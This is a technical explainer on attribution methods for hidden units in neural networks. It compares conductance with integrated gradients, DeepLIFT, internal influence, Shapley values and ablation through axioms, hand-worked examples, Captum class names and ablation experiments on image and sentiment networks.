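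3. Completeness: the scores in the layer add up to F(x) − F(x′).
4. Partition consistency: suppose the inputs and the hidden units can be divided into matching groups, so that the units in each group depend only on the inputs in the matching group. Then each group of units gets the same total as its group of inputs.

Linearity, insensitivity and completeness determine each hidden unit's score when g is linear. If g = ay₁ + by₂, the term ay₁ doesn't depend on y₂, so y₁ must get credit for all of the change in ay₁, which is a times the change in y₁. Methods that satisfy these axioms can give different scores only when the network above the layer is nonlinear.

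Their first theorem shows that every method satisfying those three axioms is a hidden-layer path method or a weighted average of several. A hidden-layer path method applies path integrated gradients to the layer's activations, along some path from their baseline values to their actual ones. The path may depend on the input, the baseline and h, but not on g.

The proof covers only bounded discrete domains, where activations are whole numbers between fixed limits and a difference between neighbouring grid points replaces the gradient. Any function on such a grid is a sum of step functions. Given linearity and insensitivity, each unit's score must therefore be a weighted sum of g's differences in that unit's direction. Completeness then makes the weights behave like a flow from the baseline to the input, in which the amount entering each intermediate grid point equals the amount leaving it.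 By a standard result about network flows, any such flow can be divided into paths. For g = y₁·y₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), for example, half the flow could go through (1, 0) and half through (0, 1), which gives each unit 1/2.

Activations in a real network vary continuously, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Dhamdhere and colleagues thought a continuous proof would need heavy mathematical machinery and have "little practical relevance". But proving the continuous case is more than a formality, because Lundstrom and colleagues left a very similar continuous statement about attributions to inputs as an open conjecture in 2022.

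Even on a grid, the theorem rules out little, because the path can take any route within the limits. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of the function x₁·x₂. Their path goes clockwise around the unit square n times, then follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Each circuit adds 1 to the attribution of x₁ and subtracts 1 from that of x₂, so after 100 circuits the attributions are 100.5 and −99.5. These attributions still satisfy linearity, insensitivity and completeness.

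### Why the path should depend on the layers below

An obvious choice of path is another straight line, drawn between the layer's two activation vectors. This is IG applied to the hidden layer as if it were the input:

$$\mathrm{LayerIG}_j = (y_j - y'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g\big(y' + t(y - y')\big)}{\partial y_j}\,dt$$

Straight-line layer IG is a different score from conductance, which follows the induced path. One of the substitutes for conductance that Arora and colleagues describe interpolates over activations in a straight line.

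Dhamdhere and colleagues use partition consistency to argue against using a straight-line path. They call a path oblivious if it does not depend on h, the network below the layer. Their second theorem is that no method using a single oblivious path satisfies partition consistency when the input attributions come from IG.

Their counterexample computes the product x₁·x₂ through hidden units y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂, with output g = √y₁·y₂, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). IG gives each input 1/2. Since y₁ depends only on x₁, and y₂ only on x₂, partition consistency requires each unit to receive 1/2 as well.

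On the induced path, y₁ = α² and y₂ = α. The gradient with respect to y₁ is y₂/(2√y₁), which is 1/2 at every point, and y₁ changes at the rate 2α. So

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,y_1} = \int_0^1 \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

On the straight line, both activations equal t, so the same gradient is √t/2 and

$$\mathrm{LayerIG}_1 = \int_0^1 \frac{\sqrt{t}}{2}\,dt = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The paper prints 2/3 for this integral because it leaves out the factor of 1/2 from differentiating the square root. The correct value for y₁ is 1/3, and 2/3 is the score of y₂. The error doesn't affect the argument, since neither number is 1/2.

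The paper generalizes the example to y₁ = x₁^p and y₂ = x₂^q, with g undoing both powers so that the network still computes x₁·x₂. Straight-line layer IG gives y₁ a share of q/(p + q), which is only 1/10 when p = 9 and q = 1. Conductance gives it 1/2 for every p and q. Re-encoding each unit separately multiplies the unit's rate of change and the output's gradient with respect to it by factors that cancel, so conductance doesn't depend on whether a unit stores a number, its square or its ninth power.

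The published proof of the second theorem relies on the claim that IG is the only single-path method satisfying certain axioms, including symmetry. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that other paths preserve symmetry too. Their counterexample undermines this step of the proof, although it is an artificial modification of the straight line and they saw no reason to stop using straight lines.

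The theorem still holds, because a shorter argument proves it without the claim. That argument keeps g = √y₁·y₂ and puts two different networks below it. In one, the hidden units are copies of the inputs, so the output is √x₁·x₂ and IG attributes 1/3 to x₁. In the other, y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂, so the output is x₁·x₂ and IG attributes 1/2 to x₁. Both networks have the same g and the same activations at the baseline and the input, so a method that doesn't depend on h must give y₁ the same score in both. Partition consistency would require that score to be both 1/3 and 1/2, which is impossible. The argument also covers averages of several oblivious paths, which the theorem as stated doesn't.

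The third theorem is that conductance satisfies all four axioms. Dhamdhere and colleagues leave out the proofs, which are short. Linearity holds because the induced path doesn't depend on g and the integral is linear in g's gradients. Insensitivity holds because the gradient inside the integral is zero. Partition consistency holds because only the units in the matching group depend on a given input. That input's per-input conductances through those units therefore add up to its IG attribution, and its conductances through all other units are zero. Summing over the inputs in the group shows that the total conductance of the group's units equals the total IG attribution of its inputs.

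### Why the axioms don't single out conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues don't prove that conductance is the only score satisfying their axioms. In 2018 they called it "mathematically natural" but said they had no uniqueness result. In the conference version they called the induced path arguably the most natural choice and said that proving uniqueness would require another axiom.

The gap appears in an ordinary layer where every unit depends on every input. The only way to divide that layer into matching groups is to put everything in one group, and partition consistency then requires no more than completeness. Straight-line layer IG satisfies all four axioms there. A hybrid score that uses the straight line for such layers and the induced path for all others would satisfy the four axioms in every network. The hybrid is contrived, but it shows that the axioms don't determine which path to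 use in most of the layers that people study.

Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that three methods that pass scores backwards from the output layer by layer also satisfy the axioms. One of them, DeepLIFT, divides up the differences between baseline and actual activations. They object to these methods because a unit's score can change when someone rewrites another part of the network without changing what the network computes. Their example starts with g = y₁·y₂, where y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), each unit gets 1/2. They then replace y₂ with two units that each equal √x₂, and multiply all three units together. The output is still x₁·x₂, but the three methods now give every unit 1/3, so y₁ loses a third of its credit. Direct calculation shows that straight-line layer IG also gives every unit 1/3. Conductance keeps y₁ at 1/2 and gives the two new units 1/4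 each.

These examples are a good reason to prefer the induced path, even without a uniqueness theorem. Straight-line layer IG also has no obvious counterpart to per-input conductance, and its straight line can pass through combinations of activations that no input produces. In the network worked by hand above, the line's midpoint is h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.5, but h₂ is 0 whenever h₁ is 1.

### What the critique of IG's uniqueness means for conductance

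The false claim about IG's axioms was that any method satisfying linearity, insensitivity, completeness and implementation invariance must be a monotone path method or an average of several. On a monotone path, each input moves in only one direction. Implementation invariance means that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions.

Lundstrom and colleagues disproved the claim with the function x₁·x₂, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). Their path first raises x₂ to 1, which leaves the output at 0, then raises x₁ to 1, which brings the output to 1, and finally lowers x₂ to 0, which returns the output to 0. So x₁ gets an attribution of 1 and x₂ gets −1. The method satisfies all the listed axioms, but no average of monotone paths can produce a negative attribution here, because the function never decreases when either input rises. The cost-sharing theorem behind the original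 claim excluded such cases by assuming that nobody's share of a cost is negative.

They repaired the result by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If moving any input from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output, then no input may get a negative attribution. With this axiom in place of implementation invariance, they proved that for functions with continuous gradients, the methods that satisfy the axioms are exactly the monotone path methods and their averages. They extended the result to ReLU networks where the attribution exists and the paths don't run along corners.

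The repaired theorem allows many methods besides IG, including Shapley values, which average over all the orders in which the inputs could switch from their baseline to their actual values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later showed that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that changing an input's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change its attribution if the model is adjusted to match.

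These results support conductance's use of a straight line for the input, but they don't justify how it divides credit within a hidden layer, because the path induced there need not be monotone. Every input moves in one direction along IG's line, but a hidden unit that adds one lower unit and subtracts another can rise and then fall. Lundstrom and colleagues noticed this and took it as a sign that non-monotone paths are useful.

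If a layer's activations followed the detour in their counterexample, with g = y₁·y₂, the conductances of y₁ and y₂ would be 1 and −1. The negative score is reasonable because the output falls when y₂ drops back. But it violates non-decreasing positivity at the hidden layer, so the repaired theorem excludes conductance there instead of supporting it.

IG's sensitivity axiom doesn't carry over either. On the same detour with g = y₁(1 − y₂), only y₁ differs between the start and end of the path, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Yet y₂ gets all the credit, because the output rises only while y₂ is falling.

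Applying symmetry to the hidden units would restore the straight-line path, but it conflicts with partition consistency. Let g = y₁·y₂, where y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two units are interchangeable in g and have equal values at both endpoints, so symmetry would give them equal scores. But the network computes x₁²·x₂, for which IG gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂, so partition consistency requires 2/3 for y₁ and 1/3 for y₂, and conductance gives those scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues remark in a footnote that any notion of symmetry for hidden units should take into account the part of the network below them.

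Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that each proof of IG's uniqueness fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The same limitation applies to conductance. It is the only possible result once an analyst accepts IG's straight-line path for the inputs and the chain rule for dividing each gradient, but the axioms don't require both choices.

### When scores change abruptly with the input

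Lundstrom and colleagues also asked whether a small change in the input can cause a large change in the attributions. For smooth functions they found a limit. Suppose the gradient of F with respect to x_i never exceeds M in size, and F's whole gradient changes by at most L times the distance between any two points. If feature i ranges from a_i to b_i, its IG attribution changes by at most

$$M + \frac{|b_i - a_i|}{2}\,L$$

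times the distance that the input moves. The proof adapts to conductance, with a different constant, if h and g both have bounded gradients that change gradually in this sense. The limit is only informative if the constants are small.

No such limit holds for ReLU networks in general. The counterexample is F = |x₁ − x₂| with baseline (0, 0). The function has a crease along the diagonal, where x₁ = x₂. The straight line from the baseline to an input just above the diagonal lies entirely on one side of the crease, and the line to an input just below it lies entirely on the other. Crossing the diagonal reverses the sign of both gradients along the whole path. The attribution to x₁ jumps by 2, however close together the two inputs are. (The paper prints the two signs the wrong way round, but the gap is correct.)

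Conductance inherits this problem in some layers and not in others. If the hidden units are copies of x₁ and x₂, their conductances equal the IG attributions and jump in the same way. But a network could also compute |x₁ − x₂| as the sum of two units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁):

| input | F | IG of x₁ | IG of x₂ | conductance of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | conductance of ReLU(x₂ − x₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
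| (1, 1.005) | 0.005 | −1 | 1.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| (1, 0.995) | 0.005 | 1 | −0.995 | 0.005 | 0 |

The units' total conductances hardly change, because the crease lies below this layer and the output is a plain sum of the two activations. Their per-input conductances still jump: the part of ReLU(x₂ − x₁)'s conductance that comes from x₁ goes from −1 to 0, and the part from x₂ goes from 1.005 to 0.

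## Conductance and other importance scores on networks small enough to check by hand

Most alternatives to conductance are easy to compute on the two-unit network used earlier, where h₁ = 2x, h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1) and F = min(h₁ + h₂, 2). As x increases from 0 to 1, the activations (h₁, h₂) go from (0, 0) to (2, 1) and the output F rises from 0 to 2.

| score | what it measures | h₁ | h₂ | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
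| activation | how strongly the unit fires at the input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| gradient×activation | the unit's activation times the output's slope at the input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| internal influence | the output's average slope with respect to the unit, here along the line from baseline to input | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| ablation to baseline | how far the output falls if this unit alone goes back to its baseline value | 1 | 0 | 1 |
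| Shapley value | the average effect of switching the unit on, over all orders of switching | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| straight-line layer IG | the unit's share of the output's change if the activations move in a straight line | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | the unit's share of the output's change, computed from ratios of changes | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| conductance | the unit's share of the output's change as the input moves in a straight line | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

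The eight scores give six different pairs of numbers. Only the last four scores in the table give pairs that each add up to 2, the change in the output.

### Where the differences come from

Activation scores don't reflect anything above the layer, so h₁ and h₂ would still score 2 and 1 if F didn't depend on either of them. Gradient×activation uses the gradient of F, but only at x = 1. There h₁ + h₂ = 3, which is above the cap of 2, so a small change in either unit doesn't change F and both score zero.

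Gradient×activation also measures every unit from zero, whatever the unit's value at the baseline. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) makes the same point about gradients multiplied by inputs. In the saturated network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the hidden unit is zero at x = 2, so its gradient×activation is zero. Multiplying the gradient, −1, by the change in activation from the baseline gives −1 × (0 − 1) = 1, which is correct. Shrikumar and colleagues tested this variant in their 2018 paper on conductance but advised against it in most cases because it can still fail when units saturate. For example, it would also give h₁ and h₂ scores of zero.

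Internal influence avoids this problem by averaging the gradient over the whole line. As in the earlier calculation, this average is 0.75 for both units. They get the same score even though h₁ changes twice as much as h₂, because the score leaves out how much each unit changes.

Ablating h₁ by fixing it at 0 gives F = min(0 + 1, 2) = 1, a drop of 1. Fixing h₂ at 0 gives F = min(2 + 0, 2) = 2, so h₂ scores zero. Conductance gives h₂ 0.5 because h₂ contributed half of the output's rise between x = 0.5 and x = 0.75. By x = 1, h₁ is large enough to reach the cap without h₂. The ablation result is the better guide for deleting a unit without changing the prediction at x = 1, but it only applies to that input. At x = 0.75, removing h₂ would reduce the output from 2 to 1.5.

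Ablation can also miss the contributions of two units when either one alone is enough to produce the output. In the 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂) with both inputs at 1. Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, so ablation gives each input a score of zero, although together they raised the output from 0 to 1. IG gives each input a score of 1/2.

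The Shapley value averages each unit's contribution over the two possible orders. If h₁ goes first, it raises F from 0 to 2 and h₂ adds nothing. If h₂ goes first, it raises F to 1 and h₁ adds another 1. The averages are 1.5 for h₁ and 0.5 for h₂.

These Shapley values match the conductances only by coincidence. If the cap on F were 1.5 instead of 2, the Shapley values would be 1 and 0.5, while the conductances would be 1.25 and 0.25. Shapley values also take much more computation. The number of on–off combinations grows from four with two units to more than a million with 20. According to Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, the number of model passes grows with the factorial of the number of features. The library also offers a version that samples a limited number of orders.

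Straight-line layer IG moves the activations from (0, 0) to (2, 1). Their sum rises steadily from 0 to 3 and passes the cap two-thirds of the way along, so the average gradient is 2/3. Multiplying this by the activations' changes, 2 and 1, gives scores of 4/3 and 2/3. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gets the same multiplier, 2/3, by dividing the output's change, 2, by the sum's change, 3.

Replacing h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1) with h₂ = x shows which scores depend on the path the activations take. The activations at x = 0 and x = 1 stay the same, as does F as a function of the two units, so six of the eight scores don't change. The conductances become 4/3 and 2/3, because the activations now follow a straight line. Internal influence falls to 2/3 for both units, because the output now reaches the cap at x = 2/3.

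### The original examples, with two corrections

Dhamdhere and colleagues used three tiny networks to argue that the rival scores can go wrong. Each network has a single hidden unit y, so a complete score has to give y the whole change in the output. Two of the examples don't work as printed in 2018, but small corrections fix both:

| example | as printed | corrected | change in output | rival score | conductance |
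|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| saturation: y = 2x, x from 0 to 1 | z = max(y, 1) | z = min(y, 1) | 1 | gradient×activation: 0 | 1 |
| overshoot: y = x, z = max(y − 1, 0), x from 0 | input 1 − ε | input 1 + ε | ε | gradient×activation: 1 + ε | ε |
| sign: y = −x, z = y, x from 0 to 1 | correct | – | −1 | internal influence: +1 | −1 |

In the saturation example, the output is meant to level off at 1, but max(y, 1) stays at 1 until y reaches 1 and then rises to 2. Because it is still rising at the input, gradient×activation would be 2 there, not the zero that the paper reports. With min(y, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so gradient×activation is zero as intended. Conductance is 1 in both versions because the output changes by 1 in each.

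In the overshoot example, when y = 1 − ε, it is below the threshold of 1, so the gradient is zero and gradient×activation correctly gives zero. When y = 1 + ε, the gradient is 1 and the score is 1 + ε, although the output has risen by only ε. With ε = 0.01, the score is 1.01 for an output change of 0.01, which is about a hundred times too large.

The 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues gives a correct version of this example for an input, with the threshold at 10. When the input is 10 + ε, the gradient method assigns 10 + ε to the input and −10 to the constant term. These add up to the correct output, ε, but the input's score alone leaves out the −10.

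Dhamdhere and colleagues add that gradient×activation can even have the wrong sign, though they don't give an example. The function |y − 1| is one. As y goes from 0 to 1.5, the output falls from 1 to 0.5, so the conductance of y is −0.5. But at y = 1.5 the output is rising with a slope of 1, so gradient×activation is +1.5.

The sign example is correct as printed. The output falls by 1 because y falls by 1, but the gradient of z with respect to y is +1 everywhere, so internal influence is +1 regardless of which inputs it averages over. Unlike y, a ReLU's activation can't fall below zero, but it can fall from a positive baseline value. For example, in f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the hidden unit's conductance is 1 and its internal influence is −1.

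### Internal influence and the case for it

Leino, Sen and colleagues, who proposed internal influence, reject this criticism in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018). They distinguish attribution, the amount of the output that is due to a unit, from influence, how sensitive the output is to the unit. In the sign example, raising y would raise the output, so an influence of +1 is correct.

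Their definition is also broader than the version in the table. For a network F(x) = g(h(x)), the influence of unit j is

$$\chi_j = \int \frac{\partial g}{\partial y_j}\bigg|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

where P is a probability distribution over inputs that the analyst chooses. If P contains only one input, the score is simply the gradient at that input. If P covers all images of cats, the score describes what the network generally relies on to recognise cats. P can also cover a whole dataset, or be spread evenly along the line from a baseline to an input. Only the last of these appears in the comparison by Dhamdhere and colleagues and in Captum's InternalInfluence class.

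Influence depends heavily on P. In the two-unit network, each unit has an influence of 0 if P contains only x = 1, 0.75 if P is uniform between 0 and 1, and 1 if P is uniform between 0 and 0.5.

Leino and colleagues also let the analyst choose which output quantity to explain. To find out why a network labels a photograph "sports car" rather than "convertible", they subtract the "convertible" score from the "sports car" score and measure each unit's influence on the difference. In the image network VGG16, the most influential filter in one convolutional layer responded to the region around the car's hard top. When they explained the "sports car" score alone, the method picked out a wheel and the side of the car, which convertibles also have.

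Conductance can also explain a difference between two scores. Suppose the two-unit network has a second output, G = h₁, for a rival class. The conductances for F − G are 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 for h₁ and 0.5 for h₂, which sum to zero because F and G both rise by 2. The internal influences are −0.25 and 0.75.

Like conductance, internal influence has an axiomatic justification. Leino and colleagues start with three axioms for inputs:

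1. Linear agreement: in a linear model, an input's influence is its coefficient.
2. Distributional marginality: if two models have the same gradient with respect to an input everywhere in P, that input has the same influence in both.
3. Distribution linearity: the influence over a mixture of distributions is the same mixture of the separate influences.

The average gradient is provably the only measure that satisfies all three axioms. Two further axioms extend the result to hidden units. One requires a unit's influence to stay the same however the analyst divides up the rest of the network, as long as the unit's own computation and its effect on the output don't change. The other requires a hidden unit that perfectly predicts an input to have the same influence as that input.

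Under distributional marginality, a score cannot depend on inputs outside P. Leino and colleagues want this because a network's behaviour on inputs unlike its data is unpredictable, and they object that IG's axioms do not require it. IG's line from a black image to a photograph, for example, passes through very dark versions of the photograph. Internal influence has the same weakness when P is that line, but it also allows other choices of P.

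They reply that the demand for completeness is "difficult to get behind". They first argue that there is no reason for a measure of sensitivity to add up to the change in the output. They also point to power indices, which measure how much say each voter has in a collective decision. One well-known index satisfies completeness and another doesn't, and the game theorist Philip Straffin showed that the right choice depends on how independent the inputs are. They suspect that attribution and influence suit different purposes.

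This is a good defence of internal influence as a measure of sensitivity, but Leino and colleagues also use internal influence to rank units, and the ranking depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose the two-unit network stores h₁ at a tenth of its size, as 0.2x, and multiplies it by 10 before adding h₂. The output is the same for every x, but h₁'s influence rises from 0.75 to 7.5 while h₂'s stays at 0.75. The conductances are still 1.5 and 0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues blame this dependence on scale for poor results with internal influence in practice.

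### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje described in 2017, can score hidden units much faster than conductance. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input, and records how much every unit changes between them. Then it works backwards from the output and gives each connection a multiplier, which is the lower unit's contribution to the upper unit's change, divided by the lower unit's own change. DeepLIFT combines multipliers in the same way as gradients, by multiplying them along each route and adding the results. One backward pass therefore gives the contribution of every unit.

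For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. For a function with a single input, such as a ReLU σ applied to z, the Rescale rule sets it to the ratio of the two changes:

$$m = \frac{\sigma(z) - \sigma(z')}{z - z'}$$

where z′ is the value of z at the baseline. If z is very close to z′, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by a tiny number. In the corrected saturation example, y rises by 2 and z by 1, so m is 1/2 and y gets a score of 1. DeepLIFT also gives the correct score, ε, in the overshoot example.

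The Rescale rule can hide a contribution when a ReLU's input combines positive and negative changes. For example, min(i₁, i₂) can be computed as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). With i₁ = 3, i₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero, the Rescale rule gives the whole output of 1 to i₂, the smaller input. Sundararajan and colleagues note that IG also gives all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values would give each input 1/2. They call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

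DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately. As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains, it averages the effect of the positive change before and after adding the negative one. In the example, i₁ adds 3 to the number entering the ReLU. This raises the ReLU's value by 3 if i₁'s change is added first and by 2 if it is added second, an average of 2.5. The change of −1 from i₂ lowers the ReLU's value by 0 if added first and by 1 if added second, an average of 0.5. The network subtracts the ReLU's value from i₁, so i₁ gets a score of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and i₂ gets 0.5, the same as their Shapley values. On the two-unit network, h₁ and h₂ have effects in the same direction, so RevealCancel gives the same scores as the Rescale rule.

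In the timing test mentioned earlier, on a network that recognises handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that DeepLIFT took about 14 seconds with the Rescale rule and 15 with its default settings, which combine both rules. Conductance took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 with 100. They note that better batching would have made conductance faster. Captum's version of DeepLIFT supports only the Rescale rule, and only for a small set of nonlinear functions, so models with other nonlinear functions need extra code.

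The main objection to DeepLIFT is the one mentioned earlier, that its scores depend on how the network is written. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrated this with two networks that compute the same function:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The numbers entering the last ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both outputs are zero. They compared attributions to the inputs, but the hidden units show the same effect. With baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), both outputs rise from 0 to 1:

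| score | ReLU(x₁) in f | ReLU(x₂) in f | ReLU(x₁ − 1) in g | ReLU(x₂) in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| conductance | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The unit ReLU(x₂) is the same in both networks, but its DeepLIFT score is twice as large in g. The last ReLU's output rises by 1 in both networks, but its input rises from −1 to 1 in f and from 0 to 1 in g, so the multiplier is 1/2 in f and 1 in g. Conductance gives the unit the same score in both networks because the last ReLU is active only in the second half of the line, when ReLU(x₂) rises from 0.5 to 1.

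Straight-line layer IG gives these hidden units the same scores as the Rescale rule, as it did for h₁ and h₂. In each case, only one nonlinear step lies between the layer and the output. The two methods can disagree when there are more nonlinear steps. For the inputs of g, which are two ReLUs away from the output, the Rescale rule gives 2 and −1, while IG gives 1.5 and −0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the problem arises because the chain rule fails for ratios of finite changes. The two sides of the inequality they print are equal, because the intermediate change cancels. But their argument holds when multiple inputs jointly affect the output through several nonlinear steps, as in g. They add that training could produce either of two equivalent networks, depending on its starting point, so differences like these would be arbitrary.

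Shrikumar and colleagues accept the objection. They expect scores to differ only slightly between equivalent networks, but in this example one score doubles. Although the objection matters less to someone studying a single trained network, part of a unit's score may still reflect a detail such as where the network subtracts a constant.

### Attributing a hidden unit's own activation

All the scores above relate a hidden unit to the network's output. Neuron attribution instead treats the unit's own activation as the output and divides it among the inputs. With IG as the method, the attribution of unit y to input i is

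$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Per-input conductance has the same formula as neuron attribution, with one more factor, ∂F/∂y, inside the integral. With this factor, the scores add up to the unit's share of the change in the network's output instead of the change in the unit's activation. In the two-unit network, x is the only input, so its neuron attributions equal the full activation changes, 2 for h₁ and 1 for h₂, while its per-input conductances are 1.5 and 0.5.

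The earlier linear network, F = y₁ + 3y₂ with y₂ = x₁ − x₂, shows the difference for a unit with two inputs. As both inputs go from 0 to 1, the neuron attributions for y₂ are 1 and −1, and the per-input conductances are 3 and −3. Changing the weight on y₂ from 3 to −3 would reverse the signs of the conductances but leave the neuron attributions the same. If the weight were zero, y₂ would not affect the output, but the neuron attributions would still be 1 and −1.

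The two methods can also pick out different inputs. Suppose that both inputs go from 0 to 1 in this network:

$$y = \min(x_1, 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5), \qquad F = \min(y, 0.5)$$

In the first half of the line, x₁ raises y to 0.5. In the second half, x₂ raises y to 1, but the output has already stopped changing. The neuron attributions are 0.5 for each input, whereas the per-input conductances are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If the inputs were pixels, a picture of the neuron attributions would highlight both, because both made the unit fire. A picture of the conductances would highlight only x₁, because x₂ had no effect on the prediction.

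### Similar names for different scores

The names of these scores are easy to mix up, especially because "Neuron Integrated Gradients" has two meanings. Shrikumar and colleagues used it for conductance, but Captum's *Neuron Attribution* documentation describes NeuronIntegratedGradients as a class that attributes a unit's own activation to the inputs.

| name | quantity | returns | on the two-unit network |
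|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron Integrated Gradients (Shrikumar and colleagues) | conductance | one score per hidden unit | 1.5, 0.5 |
| LayerConductance (Captum) | conductance | one score per hidden unit | 1.5, 0.5 |
| NeuronIntegratedGradients (Captum) | neuron attribution | one score per input, for a chosen unit | 2 for h₁, 1 for h₂ |
| NeuronConductance (Captum) | per-input conductance | one score per input, for a chosen unit | 1.5 for h₁, 0.5 for h₂ |
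| LayerIntegratedGradients (Captum) | straight-line layer IG | one score per hidden unit | 4/3, 2/3 |
| InternalInfluence (Captum) | average gradient along the line from baseline to input | one score per hidden unit | 0.75, 0.75 |

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* add to the confusion by listing NeuronConductance under neuron attribution. They define neuron attribution as the contribution of each input to a hidden neuron's activation, but NeuronConductance divides up the network's output. According to the same page, a unit's NeuronConductance scores always add up to its LayerConductance score. This is true of the exact quantities, but the two classes use different integration rules by default, so the computed sum may differ slightly from the computed LayerConductance score.

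The classes also treat groups of units differently. NeuronIntegratedGradients can take a whole filter at once and attribute the sum of its activations to the inputs. Captum's NeuronConductance accepts only one unit at a time, because it also needs the gradient of the output with respect to that unit. To get a filter's per-input conductances, the user has to run NeuronConductance for each unit and add up the results.

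LayerIntegratedGradients can differ from conductance even when a layer has only one unit. Captum's code records the layer's activations at the baseline and at the input. It then runs the network on the actual input while replacing those activations with points on the straight line between the two. If a skip connection bypasses the layer, the value it carries stays fixed at its level for the actual input. For example, let h = ReLU(x) and F = h·x, with x going from 0 to 1. LayerIntegratedGradients gives h a score of 1 because it holds x at 1 while h rises. The conductance of h is 1/2 because x and h rise together.

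## Ablation and pruning experiments in image and sentiment networks

The scores compared above disagree even on a network with two hidden units, where each unit's contribution can be worked out by hand. An image network has thousands of filters, too many for this, so researchers use ablation to check whether the output changes as much as the scores suggest. DeepMind (2018) traced this approach to decades of neuroscience experiments on the effects of brain damage.

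Three studies published between 2018 and 2022 tested conductance in this way. It did much better than activation and internal influence. But two of the studies also tried multiplying a single gradient by the unit's activation, or by the activation's change from baseline. Conductance did no better than these scores, which take much less compute.

### Ablating one filter at a time

The first study, in the May 2018 version of *How Important Is a Neuron?*, used 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images with 1,000 class labels. For each photograph, Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten filters with the highest conductance, ablated them one by one, and recorded how far the logit of the network's top label fell each time. To ablate a filter, they set its constant term to minus infinity, so its ReLUs always output zero. They repeated the procedure for each rival score, apparently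 with that score's own top ten filters.

A similar test used 100 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and a network that classifies text as positive or negative. The network has 256 filters. Each filter scans windows of three to six words and passes on only its largest activation. A layer of ten neurons lies between the filters and the logit.

The table shows the Pearson correlation between each score and the effect of ablation:

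| score | image network | sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| gradient×activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Activation barely predicted the effect of ablation. One reason is that a ReLU's activation is never negative, while many filters lower the output. To measure this in the sentiment network, Dhamdhere and colleagues took each sentence and divided the absolute value of the filters' summed ablation effects by the sum of the effects' absolute values. The ratio would be 1 if every filter pushed the output in the same direction. Most ratios were far below 1, so the filters' effects on the output largely cancelled out.

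Internal influence did worse than chance on sentences. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to two factors in the conductance formula that internal influence leaves out, the change in the input and the unit's response to the input. They note that the word embeddings, which supply the change in the input, were mostly negative. This explanation is incomplete because the unit's response can also be negative, in which case the two signs cancel.

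The correlation between slopes and ablation effects can also be negative when every slope has the right sign. Suppose the output is linear in three units, with slopes of 1, 2 and 3, and the units' activations are 6, 2 and 1. Ablating each unit separately lowers the output by 6, 4 and 3, respectively. The correlation is −0.98 because the units with steeper slopes have smaller activations.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also ablated filters cumulatively, in descending order of conductance, until the network's predicted label changed. This took an average of 3.7 filters out of 5,484. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and none needed more than 16. When they instead ablated the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the label changed for only five images. A filter can have high internal influence while its activation is close to zero, and ablating such a filter has almost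 no effect.

The figure of 3.7 shows that conductance finds filters that the prediction depends on. It would be more informative with a control, but Dhamdhere and colleagues report no figure for filters chosen at random, by activation or by gradient×activation. The label is also fairly easy to change when the 1,000 classes include many similar ones, such as breeds of dog, because a slight fall in one logit may let another overtake it.

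The correlations for the image network have a different weakness. If each score was tested on its own top ten filters, the four correlations describe different sets of filters. This test also can't detect an important filter that a score missed, because it covers only that score's top ten.

Dhamdhere and colleagues left the ablation study out of the conference version of their paper and gave no reason. The empirical comparison with rival scores in that version uses feature selection, which tests whether a simple classifier can recognise a class from a few high-scoring filters.

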